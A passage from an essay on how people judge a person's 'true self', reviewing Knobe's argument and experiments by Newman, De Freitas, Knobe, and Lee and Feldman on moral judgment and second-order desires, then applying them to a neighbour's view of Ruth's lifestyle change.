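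Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that ordinary judgments work differently. In one case, Sandra craves heroin but wishes she didn't, and many people think the craving isn't part of her "true self", the person she is deep down. In another, she is repelled by heroin but wishes she weren't, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. People tend to see this aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it just as she rejected the craving. Knobe concludes that people count whichever desire they think is good as part of the true self.

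Knobe presents the reversed addict as a thought experiment and gives no figures. An earlier experiment used the same structure with a case about race. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) gave 54 undergraduates one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he believes he should favour his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. In both stories, he wishes he could stop feeling the pull.

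The students rated several statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), so lower averages mean more agreement:

| Statement about Jim | Unwanted pull towards equality | Unwanted pull towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| He actually values it, despite his conscious beliefs | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him towards it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him towards it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
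| His beliefs draw him towards it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

Only the differences in the first two rows are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The students therefore seem to have understood Jim's feelings and beliefs in much the same way in both stories, but were more willing to say that he valued equality than that he valued discrimination. Newman and colleagues also found that the ratings of his true self statistically accounted for much of the difference in what he seemed to value. This evidence is weaker, because the same students gave both ratings and either could have influenced the other.

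The experiment leaves open whether second-order preferences affect such judgments. Jim has the same kind of wish in both stories, so the wish can't explain why the ratings differ, but it might have lowered agreement in both. To find out, researchers would also need stories in which Jim is glad to feel the pull. The average of 4.41 is only slightly on the "agree" side of the midpoint, and it might have been much closer to 1 if Jim had welcomed his urge towards equality.

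Knobe's case of a student choosing between two subjects avoids the influence of morality. Sandra is strongly drawn to subject A and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study B, and she wants to stop wanting A. According to Knobe, most people think that her desire for A belongs more to her true self. If so, people sometimes side against the second-order preference even when neither desire is morally better. But Knobe doesn't give numbers for this case, and people's answers may depend on its details. Sandra's late-night reading suggests that she loves A, but nothing suggests that she would enjoy B.

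Another possibility is that observers rely on guesses about second-order preferences. Psychologists had found that acting on impulse reduces blame for a bad act but not praise for a good one. They suggested that observers assume the person welcomes a good impulse and rejects a bad one. Newman and colleagues repeated the comparison and asked about these "meta-desires". The ratings were lower for impulsive acts than for deliberate ones by nearly the same amount whether the act was bad (1.37 points) or good (1.23). For ratings of the true self, the gaps were 1.00 for bad acts and 0.04 for good ones. In this experiment, judgments about the true self fitted the asymmetry between blame and praise better than guesses about second-order preferences did.

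Observers also disagree about what is good. In a study that Newman and colleagues summarise, one man was disgusted by homosexuality but believed on reflection that it was acceptable, and another desired men but believed on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Liberal participants tended to treat only the accepting belief as part of the man's true self, while conservatives tended to treat only the disapproving belief that way. If observers were simply detecting a fact about each man's true self, their politics shouldn't have affected their answers so much.

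Similar judgments affect how people interpret change. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* reports a study in which a man takes a good or a bad drug and becomes morally better or worse. Participants judged him to be much further from his true self when he became worse, whichever kind of drug he took. But when a good drug improved him, they thought who he was had changed about as much as when a drug made him worse. The researchers hadn't predicted this and thought it might be a sampling error.

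Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two earlier studies of such changes with 803 Americans. Participants again thought that morally good changes reflected a person's true self more than bad ones. When they had to choose between the true self and the "surface self", the effect size was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 in the original. Participants' politics had a much larger effect than before, at 0.35 compared with 0.04. Lee and Feldman didn't repeat the study of the two men with conflicting beliefs and desires.

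These findings concern what observers say, and observers can be wrong, so a philosopher could accept all the findings and still maintain that Jim's wish to be rid of his urge determines what he truly values. But the findings give Ruth's neighbour a reason to be careful. Most people approve of giving up cigarettes and taking up running, even if these aren't strictly moral changes, so he may too readily conclude that she has become the person she always wanted to be. He could check by imagining a woman who, within a year, started smoking and drinking, stopped running and began going to bed late. If it wouldn't occur to him that she had wanted those preferences, he should ask what evidence he has in Ruth's case other than his approval.
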